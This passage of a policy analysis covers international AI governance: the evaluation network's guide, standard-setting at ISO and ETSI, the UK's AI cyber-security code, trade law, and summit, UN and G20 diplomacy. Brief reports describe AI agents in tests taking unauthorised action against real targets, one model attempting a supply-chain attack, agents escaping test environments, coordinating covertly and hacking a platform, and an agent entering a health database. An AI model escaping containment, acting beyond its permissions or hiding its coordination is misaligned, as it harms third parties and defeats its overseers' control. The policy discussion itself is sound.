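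Much of the other advice is about documenting and justifying choices. If the three institutes had followed the guide in 2024, they would probably have found the faults in the maths test sooner, because the guide recommends small trial runs and careful reading of logs. They could still have reported 73.3, 77.5 and 82.7 on the reading test, as long as each explained its prompts. The guide would help others understand such differences but would not remove them, so it is closer to interoperability than to harmonisation.

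The guide leaves out most of the tests that governments rely on to find dangerous abilities, including agent tasks, red teaming and uplift studies. It also excludes assessments that need specialist knowledge, open-ended tests in real-world conditions, and propensity tests, which measure how likely a model is to do something rather than whether it can. Nor does it cover how to build a new test or interpret results, although shared interpretation was one of the Network's founding priorities.

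The Network started with automated tests because new evaluators will probably run them first, which is a sensible enough reason. Later guides may cover other kinds of tests, and the members plan to give particular attention to agents next.

### Whose work the guide draws on

The guide's references to each member's work are one possible sign of national influence. The table counts those in the text, footnotes and glossary, but not the bibliography. NIST AI 800-2 is a draft American guide to automated benchmark tests, and Moonshot is Singapore's testing software.

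| Work | Origin | References |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI 800-2 | US | 10 |
| Paper on cheating by AI agents | US | 1 |
| Paper on analysing logs | US and UK jointly | 2 |
| AISI's own research | UK | 5 |
| Inspect | UK | 4 |
| Moonshot | Singapore | 4 |
| Starter Kit for testing AI applications | Singapore | 3 |
| Code of practice for general-purpose AI | EU | 1 |

NIST AI 800-2 is clearly the most cited document. But if the joint paper counts for both countries, American work has 13 references and British work 11, so the American lead depends largely on whether you count a single document or all of a country's work. NIST and AISI's blog each have three entries in the bibliography.

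Many of the references only tell readers where to find more detail, and every mention of Inspect comes with a mention of Moonshot. Two borrowings are more substantial. The guide credits NIST AI 800-2 with informing its three test-design principles (comparability, realism and cost control), and refers readers to AISI's protocol for more on dividing up the questions. The Americans seem to have had more influence on the overall design and the British on elicitation.

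The count of references shows where the guide's readers will go next, which gives NIST some lasting influence. If NIST revises its draft, it will change the advice behind ten of the Network's references without needing the other nine members' consent. The count doesn't show who drafted which passage, which ideas went in without a citation, or whether any evaluator has changed its practice because of the guide. Some references may have been included as a courtesy to a member whose support the others wanted.

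### American interests and shared science

The American and British governments describe the purpose of this work differently. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI aims to further technical practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and promises that it will keep advocating for American interests. The UK government emphasises "shared scientific understanding" and public trust.

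The British government also wants influence. In the same announcement, its AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that the UK would "lead from the front" and shape the global future of AI. The Americans are more open about whose interests their influence should serve. NIST credits CAISI with founding the Network and says that the members' early consensus reflected much of CAISI's own work. It has some grounds for this, because the US institute co-led the first tests and chaired the Network at the start, but the mission statement came from all ten members.

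Members' national interests conflict less often when the network keeps its agenda narrow. Those interests hardly affect a discussion of how many questions to hold back for a final test, but they could matter a great deal in deciding whether a common test should check models for political bias, or whether to publish a result that embarrassed an American developer.

Politics can also affect the Network through its members. Cooperation between agencies works best when each has some freedom to make technical decisions, and CAISI may now have less of that freedom. In November 2026 ABC News reported that CAISI's staff were answering to the White House, that it had no permanent leader and that it had stopped publishing its research. Its experts can still agree on a method with their British colleagues, but the agreement is less useful if political staff can overrule them.

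### What a narrow agenda gains and avoids

Supporters of the narrow agenda can point out that the Network has survived when other cooperation broke down. The Trump administration renamed the American institute CAISI but kept it in the Network. CAISI hosted the San Diego meeting in December 2025, the same month Washington suspended its technology deal with the UK. The United States was still a member when the Network completed its guide seven months later. It would probably have left by then if the Network had set limits on American models.

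This evidence has limits. The United States did not join the July 2025 exercise, which was as technical as anything the Network has done, so a narrow agenda doesn't guarantee that members will take part. Such an agenda also didn't protect AISI in September 2026, when the White House interrupted its access to new American models. The members are mostly allies that disagree about trade and regulation. China, the more serious rival, has never belonged, so the Network's record can't show whether technical work would keep real adversaries cooperating.

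The opposing complaint is that the Network avoids the decisions that matter for safety. It has not said what result would make a model too dangerous to release, or what a government should do about such a model. In early 2026 its members had not agreed on whether evaluations should use a "risk model", an account of how the ability under test could lead to real harm. Without one, a government may not be able to tell whether a model's score of 80% on a biology test is cause for concern.

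This complaint fairly describes what the Network has produced so far, but it is a weaker argument against starting with methods, because a common danger threshold would mean little while testers could get results nine points apart on the same model. The Network's slow pace is a stronger objection. It took more than seven months after San Diego to finish guidance on the simplest kind of test. The guide leaves out six other kinds, and covering them one at a time at that speed would take nearly four years, during which the most capable models will have changed many times. Members could go faster by dividing the work among themselves, as they did with the three papers for Seoul.

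They could also test the guide cheaply by repeating the 2024 exercise. Several institutes would independently use the guide to test the same new model, comparing scores only at the end. If the scores still differed by nine points, the next guide would need firmer rules on prompting.

Individual members are moving ahead of the Network on the harder subjects. CAISI has drafted guidance on measuring uplift, and the Network has nothing comparable. If CAISI finishes first, other institutes may adopt its method, including what it compares a model's help with. The UK coordinates the Network, but its best chance of shaping the common method on uplift may be to comment on CAISI's draft before the consultation closes.

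## From a national code to an international standard

Evaluators can ignore even the best method for measuring uplift, whoever wrote it, while it is only guidance. A government that wants auditors to check that evaluators follow a method, or wants laws to cite it, usually takes it to a formal standards body.

### How a standards body makes a standard

ISO works on AI through a joint committee with the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). The members of both are national standards bodies, such as the British Standards Institution (BSI), and each country has one vote. A standard normally goes through five stages.

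1. **Proposal.** A member proposes a project, often with a first draft. Two-thirds of the committee's participating members who vote must approve it, and several must offer experts.
2. **Drafting.** A working group writes the text under a project leader. Its experts come from companies, universities and governments.
3. **National comments.** Each national body can propose changes, and the group has to answer them.
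4. **Vote.** National bodies have 12 weeks to vote. The draft passes if at least two-thirds of the participating members who vote support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against.
5. **Publication.** ISO publishes the text, sometimes after a second vote. The whole process usually takes between 18 months and three years.

Suppose 35 countries vote, 30 of them participating members. If nine participating members oppose the draft and everyone else supports it, the draft has the required two-thirds of participating members but still fails, because nine of 35 votes is 25.7%, above the one-quarter limit on opposition. If one opponent abstains instead, opposition falls to eight of 34 votes, or 23.5%, and the draft passes. Settling one doubtful country's objection before the vote can therefore decide the result.

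A well-prepared government gains most of its advantage early in the process. If it supplies the first draft, other countries have to argue for each change, and anything that nobody questions stays in. If its expert leads the project, that person turns vague comments into specific wording. The chair manages the timetable and judges when members have reached consensus, though ISO expects chairs to set aside their national positions. Writing the first draft is probably the most useful of these roles for the UK, because it takes expertise and staff time but doesn't require a large market.

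Companies have a more direct role at ETSI, the European Telecommunications Standards Institute, because they can join it themselves, as can universities and government departments. Its technical committees try to reach consensus, but if they have to vote, companies with a higher turnover get more votes. A committee can approve a Technical Specification on its own, but a European Standard also needs a vote by national standards bodies, in which larger countries' votes count for more. BSI still takes part for the UK because it kept its membership of the European standards system after Brexit.

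### Whose companies get their way

For their 2011 book *The New Global Rulers*, the political scientists Tim Büthe and Walter Mattli surveyed American and European companies in several industries about international standard-setting at ISO and IEC. Their questions included how early companies heard about new proposals and whether they managed to influence them. European companies tended to hear earlier and have more influence, despite the enormous economic and technical power of the United States.

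Büthe and Mattli attributed this to how countries organise standard-setting at home. European countries typically have one main national body, which collects companies' views and takes a single position to ISO. The United States has several hundred competing standards organisations, so American companies often learned of a proposal too late to change it easily, or arrived with conflicting views. In accounting, where the United States had one dominant standard-setter, American companies were much better placed to influence international standards.

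These findings rest partly on companies' own accounts of their success, and the surveys predate China's rise as a major participant. The findings also don't mean that Americans will lose in AI. When ISO and IEC created their AI committee in 2017, the American standards institute took on the secretariat and an American became the first chair. Still, the explanation is encouraging for the UK, which can't enlarge its market but can prepare early and send BSI, ministers and AISI into a negotiation with the same position.

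### The British code at ETSI

The UK did this with its code of practice for the cyber security of AI, which became a European Standard in under 11 months.

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May to August 2024 | The UK consults on a draft code |
| 31 January 2025 | The UK publishes the code |
| 15 April 2025 | ETSI completes a Technical Specification, TS 104 223 |
| 8 September to 8 December 2025 | National bodies comment and vote on a European Standard |
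| 8 December 2025 | ETSI adopts it as EN 304 223 |
| 30 September 2026 | Deadline for national bodies to adopt it and withdraw conflicting standards |

The UK government planned for an international standard from the beginning. Its *Call for Views on the Cyber Security of AI* paired the code with a global standard, and 80% of respondents endorsed the plan. The *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) used the vocabulary of standards bodies, in which "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation, so ETSI had little to reword. The government also commissioned a security specialist to write an implementation guide, which it planned to submit as the basis of ETSI's guide, according to its *AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*.

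The requirements hardly changed. The final text, ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025), has 13 principles and 72 provisions. The first nine principles contain 57 provisions, and 53 of these match the British code word for word, apart from spelling and footnotes. In the other four provisions, ETSI changed the name of the document, added two cross-references and replaced a "may" with a "can".

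The definitions changed more. ETSI replaced "UK consumers" with "consumers" and removed a reference to British data-protection guidance, along with citations of Deloitte and Microsoft. It also explained how the code's "developers" and "system operators" correspond to roles in the EU's AI Act, which should help companies that have to follow both. One definition still refers to "the voluntary Code", which is apparently an oversight.

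This is strong evidence that the UK shaped the text, but it doesn't show that the UK persuaded many others to change their views. The code built on guidelines from the British and American cyber-security agencies, which 19 international partners had endorsed in November 2023, so much of the persuading was over before ETSI began. The content was also fairly uncontroversial, covering matters such as training staff, keeping an inventory of models and data, limiting an AI system's access to other systems, and deleting a model securely at the end of its life.

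Of the 72 provisions, 49 contain a requirement and 23 contain only recommendations. For example, developers must test a model's security before releasing it to others, but the standard only recommends that they use independent testers. It sets no pass mark and doesn't cover dangerous abilities such as helping someone make a biological weapon.

SecurityWorldMarket's *ETSI releases global EN standard for securing AI* (2026) reports that national standards bodies approved the text by vote. Estonia's edition of the ETSI standard took effect on 31 December 2025, and Slovenia published the text in January 2026. National bodies in the ETSI system have to adopt every European Standard, so it would be a mistake to count each adoption as a separate diplomatic success. The adoptions also don't show whether companies have improved their security because of the standard. ETSI has been working on a way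 to assess conformity, which would at least let a customer check a supplier's claims.

The UK also gave up some control over its own code by promising to update it to mirror the ETSI standard. In *ETSI sets out new European standard to strengthen AI cyber security*, techUK said it expected the update soon. If British officials later want a stricter provision in the international text, they will have to persuade ETSI's members. They could add the provision to the British code alone, but the two texts would then diverge.

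### How a voluntary standard becomes compulsory

EN 304 223 became a national standard in many countries without becoming law in any of them. A standard can gain legal force in several ways, and one of the most far-reaching is through world trade law.

Article 2.4 of the Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, part of the *Agreement Establishing the World Trade Organization*, requires countries to use relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, as a basis for their technical regulations. This applies when a country needs a regulation and a relevant standard exists or is nearly complete. A country may depart from a standard that would be an ineffective or inappropriate way to achieve a legitimate objective, for example because of fundamental climatic or geographical factors or fundamental technological problems.

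If an international standard for testing chatbots' safeguards contained only English prompts, Kenya could argue that it was ineffective for people who use chatbots in Kiswahili, and write its own test. Kenya would find it harder to justify a completely different test for imported products if the standard covered Kiswahili well. Article 4 of the *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade* applies the same rule to voluntary national standards by requiring governments to make their central standards bodies follow a Code of Good Practice.

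The rule can override even a large market's regulations. The EU once reserved the name "sardines" for a single species of fish, although an international food standard let producers sell others under names such as "Pacific sardines". Peru, which exported a different species, challenged the EU's regulation at the WTO and won in 2002. The judges found that the international standard could achieve the EU's aims, including preventing confusion among shoppers.

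British officials call EN 304 223 a global standard, but it might not count as an international one under Article 2.4. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the WTO's Appellate Body held that an international standards body must be open to the relevant bodies of at least all WTO members. ETSI has members from around the world, but only European national bodies vote on its European Standards. A government that wanted to rely on Article 2.4 would be much safer using an ISO or IEC standard.

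Article 2.4 applies to rules about products, but many people use AI models through a website, which may make the model a service under trade law. Enforcement is weaker than it was for Peru. The Appellate Body has been unable to hear appeals since the end of 2019, so a losing government can block a ruling by appealing. Article 2.4 also does not oblige a country without AI rules to write any.

Governments can also refer to a standard in their laws. Under the EU's AI Act, a company that follows certain European standards is presumed to meet the corresponding legal requirements. The Estonian entry for EN 304 223 lists no related EU directive or regulation, which suggests that it doesn't have this status. If the European Commission requested a similar standard to support the Act, the UK's BSI could join the discussion but not the decision to adopt it, because a 2022 reform limited such decisions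 to national bodies from the EU and the wider European Economic Area.

Britain has already turned part of one code into law. It published a code on the security of internet-connected consumer products in October 2018, which ETSI turned into a specification in 2019 and a European Standard in 2020. Since April 2024, five and a half years after the code was published, British law has banned easily guessable default passwords on these products and required manufacturers to say how customers can report security flaws and how long products will receive updates. The law includes only a few of the code's 13 guidelines, but foreign manufacturers must follow those to sell in Britain.

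Public procurement can be quicker, because a government can put a standard into its contracts without passing a law about the whole market. If the National Health Service bought AI systems only from companies that met EN 304 223, an American supplier would have to meet it to win a contract. *Working towards a European baseline for secure AI*, by Hall, a civil servant at the UK's technology department, lists procurement among the standard's uses. RAND describes a similar American option, in which the government would authorise AI developers for federal use. Procurement affects only companies that want the government's business, and a developer might sell the government a secure version of a model and everyone else a less secure one.

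### AISI's October statement

Cyber security was a good subject for a first standard because companies had decades of experience with ordinary software. The UK is now attempting a harder subject, the development of the most capable AI. Burnham told the United Nations in September 2026 that the UK would work towards principles and standards for doing this securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI then published *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* on 12 October 2026.

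AISI thinks progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risks and oversee their systems. It is most concerned about the gap during development. Much of the testing described so far is meant to help decide whether to release a model, but AISI warns that risks now emerge earlier, while companies are still building their systems. It wants new technical practices and controls for that stage.

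AISI disclosed a related problem in one of its own routine hacking evaluations in 2026, when AI agents took sustained action against real people and organisations without permission. It later investigated why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target through software the target relies on. Testing a model just before public release would be too late to prevent such an incident, because the harm can happen during the test.

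AISI plans to develop the new practices with companies and other technical bodies, and hopes that they "could later inform formal technical standards". This would follow the same route as the cyber-security code. AISI stresses that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". A voluntary approach makes sense for an institute that depends on those developers for access, and they may speak more freely about their failures if AISI isn't drafting a law. But it also lets a company decline to use a control it finds too expensive.

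Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee wants to go further. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), its report, also identifies weak controls on training, containment and the use of models inside companies before release. This is one of ten gaps it lists in the UK's framework. Another is the lack of any legal power to access a model or stop its deployment. The committee suggests a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm. Parliament could pass such a duty first and leave the technical detail to AISI's practices. The voluntary work would then gain legal force much sooner than the rules on connected products did.

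### Speed and legitimacy

The cyber-security code became a Technical Specification 11 months after consultation began, and a European Standard after almost 19. If AISI had started consulting on a draft on the day of its October statement, the same pace would produce a specification in September 2027 and a European Standard in May 2028, after the UK's G20 presidency. Both would probably come later, since AISI still has to develop the practices with companies. Any standards the UK offers the G20 will almost certainly have to start as something less formal.

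ETSI adopted the standard fairly quickly, but AI still changed in the meantime. The final text cites the 2023 trial version of OpenAI's safety framework, which OpenAI had replaced in April 2025, eight months before adoption. The text also never uses the word "agent". Neither problem seriously weakens the standard, because the citation is only background and the provision on limiting a system's access to other systems applies to agents too. General duties like that one can last for years, while a list of hacking tasks, or a rule about how long to let an agent try them, would go out of date much sooner.

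The industry may be able to move faster on its own. Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have discussed creating a standards body to test advanced models before deployment. The idea came from an essay in which Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a US-led body like the one through which American brokers regulate themselves. In October the White House and leading AI companies released a voluntary commitment that also points towards self-regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) considers it largely positive but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

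A few companies that know their own systems could agree on a test in weeks. But they would be choosing the test they have to pass, and countries without a frontier developer would have no vote. National comments and votes are slow partly because they give outsiders a chance to find such problems. They don't guarantee fairness, since taking part requires experts with time to read drafts, and companies can usually spare more of them than small governments can.

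*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) suggests running several groups in parallel. One would consist of the countries that signed a declaration at the Seoul summit, another would add China, and a third would be open to everyone. The institutes would keep the groups' work consistent. The smallest group could then move first without making its text final for everyone else, although the later groups would still have to argue against an existing draft.

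The more a standard decides what risks the public must accept, the stronger the case for a slower process. Engineers from a few companies can reasonably agree on how to record an agent's actions, but they have a much weaker claim to decide how much help with a biological weapon is tolerable. The Commons committee argues that such decisions belong to a government accountable to Parliament. A vote at ISO wouldn't provide that accountability, because the national bodies that vote there don't answer to the electorate.

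ETSI puts general duties in the European Standard and publishes a separate implementation guide, which it can revise without another vote by national bodies. This division seems workable, and AISI could use it for frontier AI, with a formal standard requiring developers to test and contain models during training and a guide describing the current tests. An auditor would then need to know which edition of the guide applied on the day of the test, and AISI would have to keep some of its best people working on new editions.

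## Summits, the UN and the G20

Writing a formal standard for frontier AI would take longer than the UK's G20 presidency will last, so the UK will have to offer the other members a political text instead. The host of a summit has a good deal of influence over such a text, most of it before the leaders arrive.

### What a chair controls

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the European Union and the African Union. It has no charter or permanent staff, so the country that holds the presidency runs it for a year. That country chooses the agenda, circulates the first drafts, sends the invitations and sets the dates.

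In 2026 the United States called a meeting of G20 innovation ministers at Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and centred it on a set of pro-growth policies called the Carolina Principles. *ABD'den G20 üyelerine teknolojide "ortak ilke" çağrısı* (Gökkoyun, 2026) reports that a working group finished the principles within a few months. President Trump had announced in November 2025 that South Africa would not be invited to the 2026 G20 summit, and the ministers issued their statement only in the name of those "who assembled in Chapel Hill".

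Chairs of other bodies do the same on a smaller scale. France used its presidency of the UN Security Council in September 2026 to call the Council's first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic cooperation on digital policy in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

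The first draft is probably the most valuable of these tools. Suppose a text's strictness can range from 0 (no promises) to 10. The most reluctant member prefers a 2 and dislikes a text more the further it is from 2. Having no text is equivalent to a 0, so this member will accept anything up to about 4. Everyone else would accept a 9. A chair that wants an 8 will draft a 4, while a chair that agrees with the reluctant member will draft a 2. Holding the presidency therefore lets the stricter country raise the text by 2 points, but the result is still 4 points below what it wants because every member must agree. If the reluctant member preferred a 0, no chair could get a text that contained any promises.

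The chair has to know where that limit is. The political scientist Jonas Tallberg argued in his 2010 article *The Power of the Chair* that chairs learn more than anyone else about what each party will really accept, because the parties confide in them. They can use this knowledge to break a deadlock and to tilt the result towards their own preferences.

Consensus is harder to reach with more members and more precise promises. If each of the G20's 21 members independently had a 99% chance of accepting a vague clause, all of them would accept it 81% of the time. If a precise version lowered each member's chance to 95%, all 21 would accept it only 34% of the time, while a group of eight like-minded countries would accept it 66% of the time. Governments don't decide independently, and everyone can guess which two or three are likely to object, but a chair still loses votes by making a clause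 more precise.

When a member objects, the chair can publish the text under its own name. This happened with the G20 finance ministers' text in the same week as the Chapel Hill meeting. MLex's *G20 members agree to innovation statement, split with China on global trade* (2026) reports that China objected to passages on trade imbalances and debt. The finance text came out as a "Chair's Statement" (G20, 2026). The UK could do the same in 2027, but it could not then claim that the G20 had agreed.

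### Obligation, precision and delegation

Political texts differ in more than whether they are legally binding. In their 2000 article *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal compared agreements on three dimensions. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the states that accept it. Precision is how clearly the rule defines what they must do. Delegation is how much authority they give a third party, such as a court or inspectorate, to interpret and apply the rule.

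An agreement can score high on obligation, precision or delegation and low on the other two. "Countries shall take appropriate measures against serious AI incidents" would be binding in a treaty but imprecise. "Developers should report a theft of model weights within 72 hours" is precise even if it is voluntary. Neither involves delegation unless someone outside the government has the job of checking compliance.

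Abbott and Snidal argued that governments may deliberately choose soft agreements over treaties because they give up less sovereignty, can agree sooner, and can change course when they learn more. All three reasons apply to AI, where any exact rule may soon be out of date. However, soft promises are less credible because they are easier to break.

### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The four global AI summits held so far produced only soft agreements, and they show how much depends on the host.

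| Summit | Who agreed | Main promises | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | Identify shared risks; support a scientific report on them | An interim report in 2024, full ones in 2025 and 2026 |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU (leaders); 27 and the EU (ministers); 16 companies, later 20 | Companies to publish safety frameworks; ministers to work on risk thresholds | Frameworks from 12 companies by March 2025; no shared thresholds |
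| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, including China but not the US or UK | Make AI open, inclusive and sustainable | A foundation for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Nearly 90 countries and organisations, including the US, UK and China | Spread AI's benefits more widely, through voluntary projects | Too early to judge |

The Bletchley summit was Rishi Sunak's idea. Earlier in 2023 he had met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, who told him that the pace of progress had surprised even them, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). As host, he invited China, which was controversial at the time.

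China signed the declaration, which contained no specific duties. The more concrete outcome was a plan for governments to help test new models before and after release. Only ten countries, the EU and a group of companies took part in the plan, without China, and the UK published it as a chair's statement. Even at the first summit, the host could not get a single text that was both widely supported and useful, so it sensibly produced two.

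The promises companies made at Seoul were the most precise of the series. Each company agreed to define the point at which a model's risks would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that point. The companies had until the Paris summit to publish their frameworks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted 12 published policies by March 2025, all from signatories. That is a respectable rate for a voluntary promise, although each company chose its own thresholds and judged for itself whether it had crossed them.

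The ministers at Seoul also hoped to develop proposals on common risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but none appeared there. The scientific report did much better. It had a named chair, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, a British-funded secretariat and a deadline. The thresholds also had a deadline, but nobody was assigned to write them. They also required governments to agree on how much danger to tolerate, which is much harder than summarising research.

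After the Seoul summit, the focus shifted from safety towards investment, access and development. Britain had called its meeting an AI Safety Summit, while France held an "AI Action Summit" and India an "AI Impact Summit". The number of signatories rose as safety promises became less specific. At New Delhi, several leading developers promised to publish anonymised data on how people use AI and to improve testing in more languages, but these commitments were much weaker than a promise not to release a dangerous model. Britain had started the series but could not decide what later hosts did with it. The G20 presents the same difficulty, because South Korea is due to take over the presidency in 2028 and will decide how much time to spend on anything agreed in 2027.

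### A treaty with few details

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI, the Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence. The treaty opened for signature in September 2024. The UK, the United States and the EU signed on the first day, Canada and Japan in February 2025 and Switzerland a month later. The treaty needed five ratifications, including three from Council of Europe members, to enter into force, but no signatory had ratified it a year after it opened.

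On Abbott and Snidal's dimensions, the Council of Europe's AI convention is high on obligation but fairly low on precision and delegation. Countries that ratify it must assess and reduce the risks AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and give people a way to challenge decisions that harm them, but they choose the measures themselves. The treaty covers public authorities. For private companies, each country can apply the treaty's obligations or address the risks in another way. Governments do not have to apply the treaty to national security, and it excludes national defence.

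Countries have to report to a conference of the parties, which can discuss their progress but has no court or inspectors to enforce the treaty. The treaty does not specify how to test a frontier model or how soon to report an incident. A government could ratify it, comply fully, and still not know whether a model released that week could help someone build a weapon. For the UK, a treaty would be better than a non-binding agreement only if the extra obligation is worth the time and vague wording needed to secure it.

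### September 2026 at the United Nations

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the UN General Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five speeches four years earlier, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The debate followed some alarming incidents. A UN scientific panel had described how a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environments in July, coordinated through an unauthorised message board and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. During the same week, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics.

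Finland and Norway led the most ambitious initiative of the week. The official text, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), makes three requests:

1. Companies should develop transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before deployment and independent evaluation by people with enough access to judge the risks.
2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious safety incidents, and make sure that countries in every region have access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
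3. UN members should build on existing mechanisms and explore an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

Reports differ on how many countries signed. The official list of 21 September has 22 names from 20 countries and the European Commission. Finland appears twice because both its president and its prime minister signed. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives the total as 22 leaders from 20 countries, without listing the Commission separately. A day later, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported 21 countries plus the Commission. Another country may have joined overnight, since the list remained open, or somebody may have counted Finland twice.

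The UK was not on the official list of signatories, but five of its eight bilateral partners on AI safety were (Australia, Canada, Germany, Norway and Singapore). The other three, France, Japan and the United States, were not, and neither was China. Only five of the G20's national members had signed the Call (Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye), so there is support for stricter rules, but it is far from a G20 consensus. No signatory is home to a developer of the most capable models.

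The Call is less strict than it first appears. Its first request is addressed to companies, and each company decides how binding the "mandatory" testing in its own protocol is, although the Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) describes the Call as urging binding safety measures. The text also does not define a serious incident or a capability threshold. The third request includes the idea of delegation, which most other AI texts avoid, but leaders asked only for countries to "explore" it.

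Canada held a narrower meeting of like-minded ministers the same month. Such a group can agree on more because it leaves out the countries most likely to refuse. The Security Council, by contrast, can bind every UN member, but its meeting on 23 September, chaired by the French foreign minister, was a briefing, so members could state their positions without negotiating a text. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science adviser, warned in his speech against any drift towards "global governance".

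### The Manchester Compact takes shape

Burnham arrived in New York with a more cautious message. He told reporters that the UK's expertise and its ties to the EU, the US and China could make it an "honest broker" in a global deal (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). He also said he didn't want to be a "doom-monger", and planned to assure Trump, whom he was about to meet for the first time as prime minister, that Britain's approach would be measured. The UK's wish to act as a broker may help to explain its absence from the Call, which neither the US nor China supports. In his speech to the General Assembly on 22 September, Burnham promised principles and standards, and AISI followed up on that promise in October.

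By the end of November, Burnham was calling for an urgent agreement. CNA's *UK's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes him saying that self-improving AI "has come a lot closer in recent months". As evidence, he published a four-page letter dated 29 November from AISI's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell.

The letter is mostly about AI that helps to build its successors. ai-monitor's *#waskannschonpassieren* (2026) summarises its figures, several of which come from the developers' own data:

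- At OpenAI, each researcher now directs nearly six eight-hour days of work by AI agents per working day, up from half a day at the start of the year. Agents complete almost half of the research tasks lasting several hours without human help.
- At Anthropic, AI leads 26% of research and development under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. About 30,000 agents work on its internal platform at the same time.
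- METR estimates from internal data that models are improving about twice as fast as they would otherwise.

These figures all show the same trend, although they measure different things and a developer has some freedom in deciding what counts as AI "leading" a project. A twelvefold rise in agent work per researcher within a year is hard to explain by counting choices alone. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) quotes the directors as saying that there are "no known methods" for ensuring a model consistently does what its developers intend.

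The letter changes what an agreement would have to cover. Bletchley and Seoul were largely about what happens before a company releases a model. If the main danger is now a developer's own agents doing research on the next model, an agreement that takes effect at release would be too late. AISI had made the same point about standards in October. Burnham's four guardrails, announced the day after the letter, don't specify a stage of development, so they could apply inside companies, but another government could just as easily read them as rules for finished products.

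AISI's promised details of new international standards could settle this. The Prime Minister's Office committed to publishing them before the G20 leaders meet in Miami, but described them only as "for discussion". Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026) gives the summit dates as 14 and 15 December. The timing makes sense because leaders who have already seen a British draft may be more willing to start from it in 2027, though the United States still controls the Miami agenda.

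The table compares the proposal with the other texts.

| Text | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration | None in law | Low | None |
| Seoul company commitments | None in law | Moderate, with a deadline | None; companies judge themselves |
| Council of Europe convention | Binding on countries that ratify, once in force | Low to moderate | Weak: reports to a conference |
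| Call for Control | None in law | Low to moderate | None yet; an institution to explore |
| G20 innovation statement | None in law | Low | None |
| Burnham's four guardrails | Undecided | Low | Unnamed "independent experts" |

France produced another text while the UK was preparing its own. *Finland's AI Safety Push* (Teige, 2026) reports that governments, researchers and companies meeting in Paris on 9 November promised to check the strongest models for dangerous abilities and to pass on warnings about serious incidents. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed President Macron's Paris Call for AI Safety and promised shutdown mechanisms. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call lacked means of enforcement (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*). The UK may therefore find it easy to get companies to endorse the guardrails in general terms, but it will need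 to ask for more if the Compact is to add anything.

### What the G20 has already agreed

On 2 September, the G20 (2026) innovation ministers, including the UK's, agreed at Chapel Hill that members should "develop their own policies and preserve national sovereignty" in governing new technologies, while still allowing for international discussions. *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026) contains the same sentence. According to Gökkoyun, Kratsios told the meeting that adopting the principles did not mean harmonising legal systems or standardising regulators.

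| Guardrail | Closest passage from Chapel Hill | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and people can step in | Support for "human-centric" and "trustworthy" AI | Any mention of human control or of stopping a system |
| Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly | Voluntary sharing of knowledge, and of supply-chain information | Any duty on developers; any mention of AI incidents |
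| Independent experts can check developers' work | Support for measurement science and real-world testing | Independence, and access to unreleased models |
| The public can be confident that AI is a force for good | Plans for health care, education and public services | Measures against misuse, beyond general references to security |

The two texts are closest on the fourth guardrail, which is also the vaguest, and furthest apart on the third. Burnham wants experts to check whether developers are managing their risks, whereas the ministers affirmed that "consumers will determine which AI models best meet their needs". Leaving the choice to consumers is reasonable for writing assistants, but it doesn't work for dangers that consumers can't see or that affect people who never bought the product.

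Some of the Carolina Principles would count against the British proposals in a negotiation. Under them, governments should consider what is lost by delaying a technology, use existing rules for each sector where they can, and keep international cooperation voluntary. A government that opposed a four-week test before release could cite the principle on delay, which the UK has already accepted.

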